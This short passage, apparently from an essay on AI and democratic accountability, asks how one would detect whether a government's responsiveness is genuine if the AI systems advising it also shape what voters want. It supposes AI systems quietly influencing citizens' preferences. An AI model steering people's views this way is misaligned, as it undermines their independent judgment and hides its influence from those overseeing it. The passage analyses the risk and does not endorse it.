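For a whole country, the equivalent question is whether policy still changes when voters change their minds. Researchers can't test this by assigning countries at random, and AI systems may influence what voters want. A government could then appear perfectly responsive to preferences that its citizens got from the same AI systems that advise it. Detecting this would require a record of what people wanted before they began consulting those systems.
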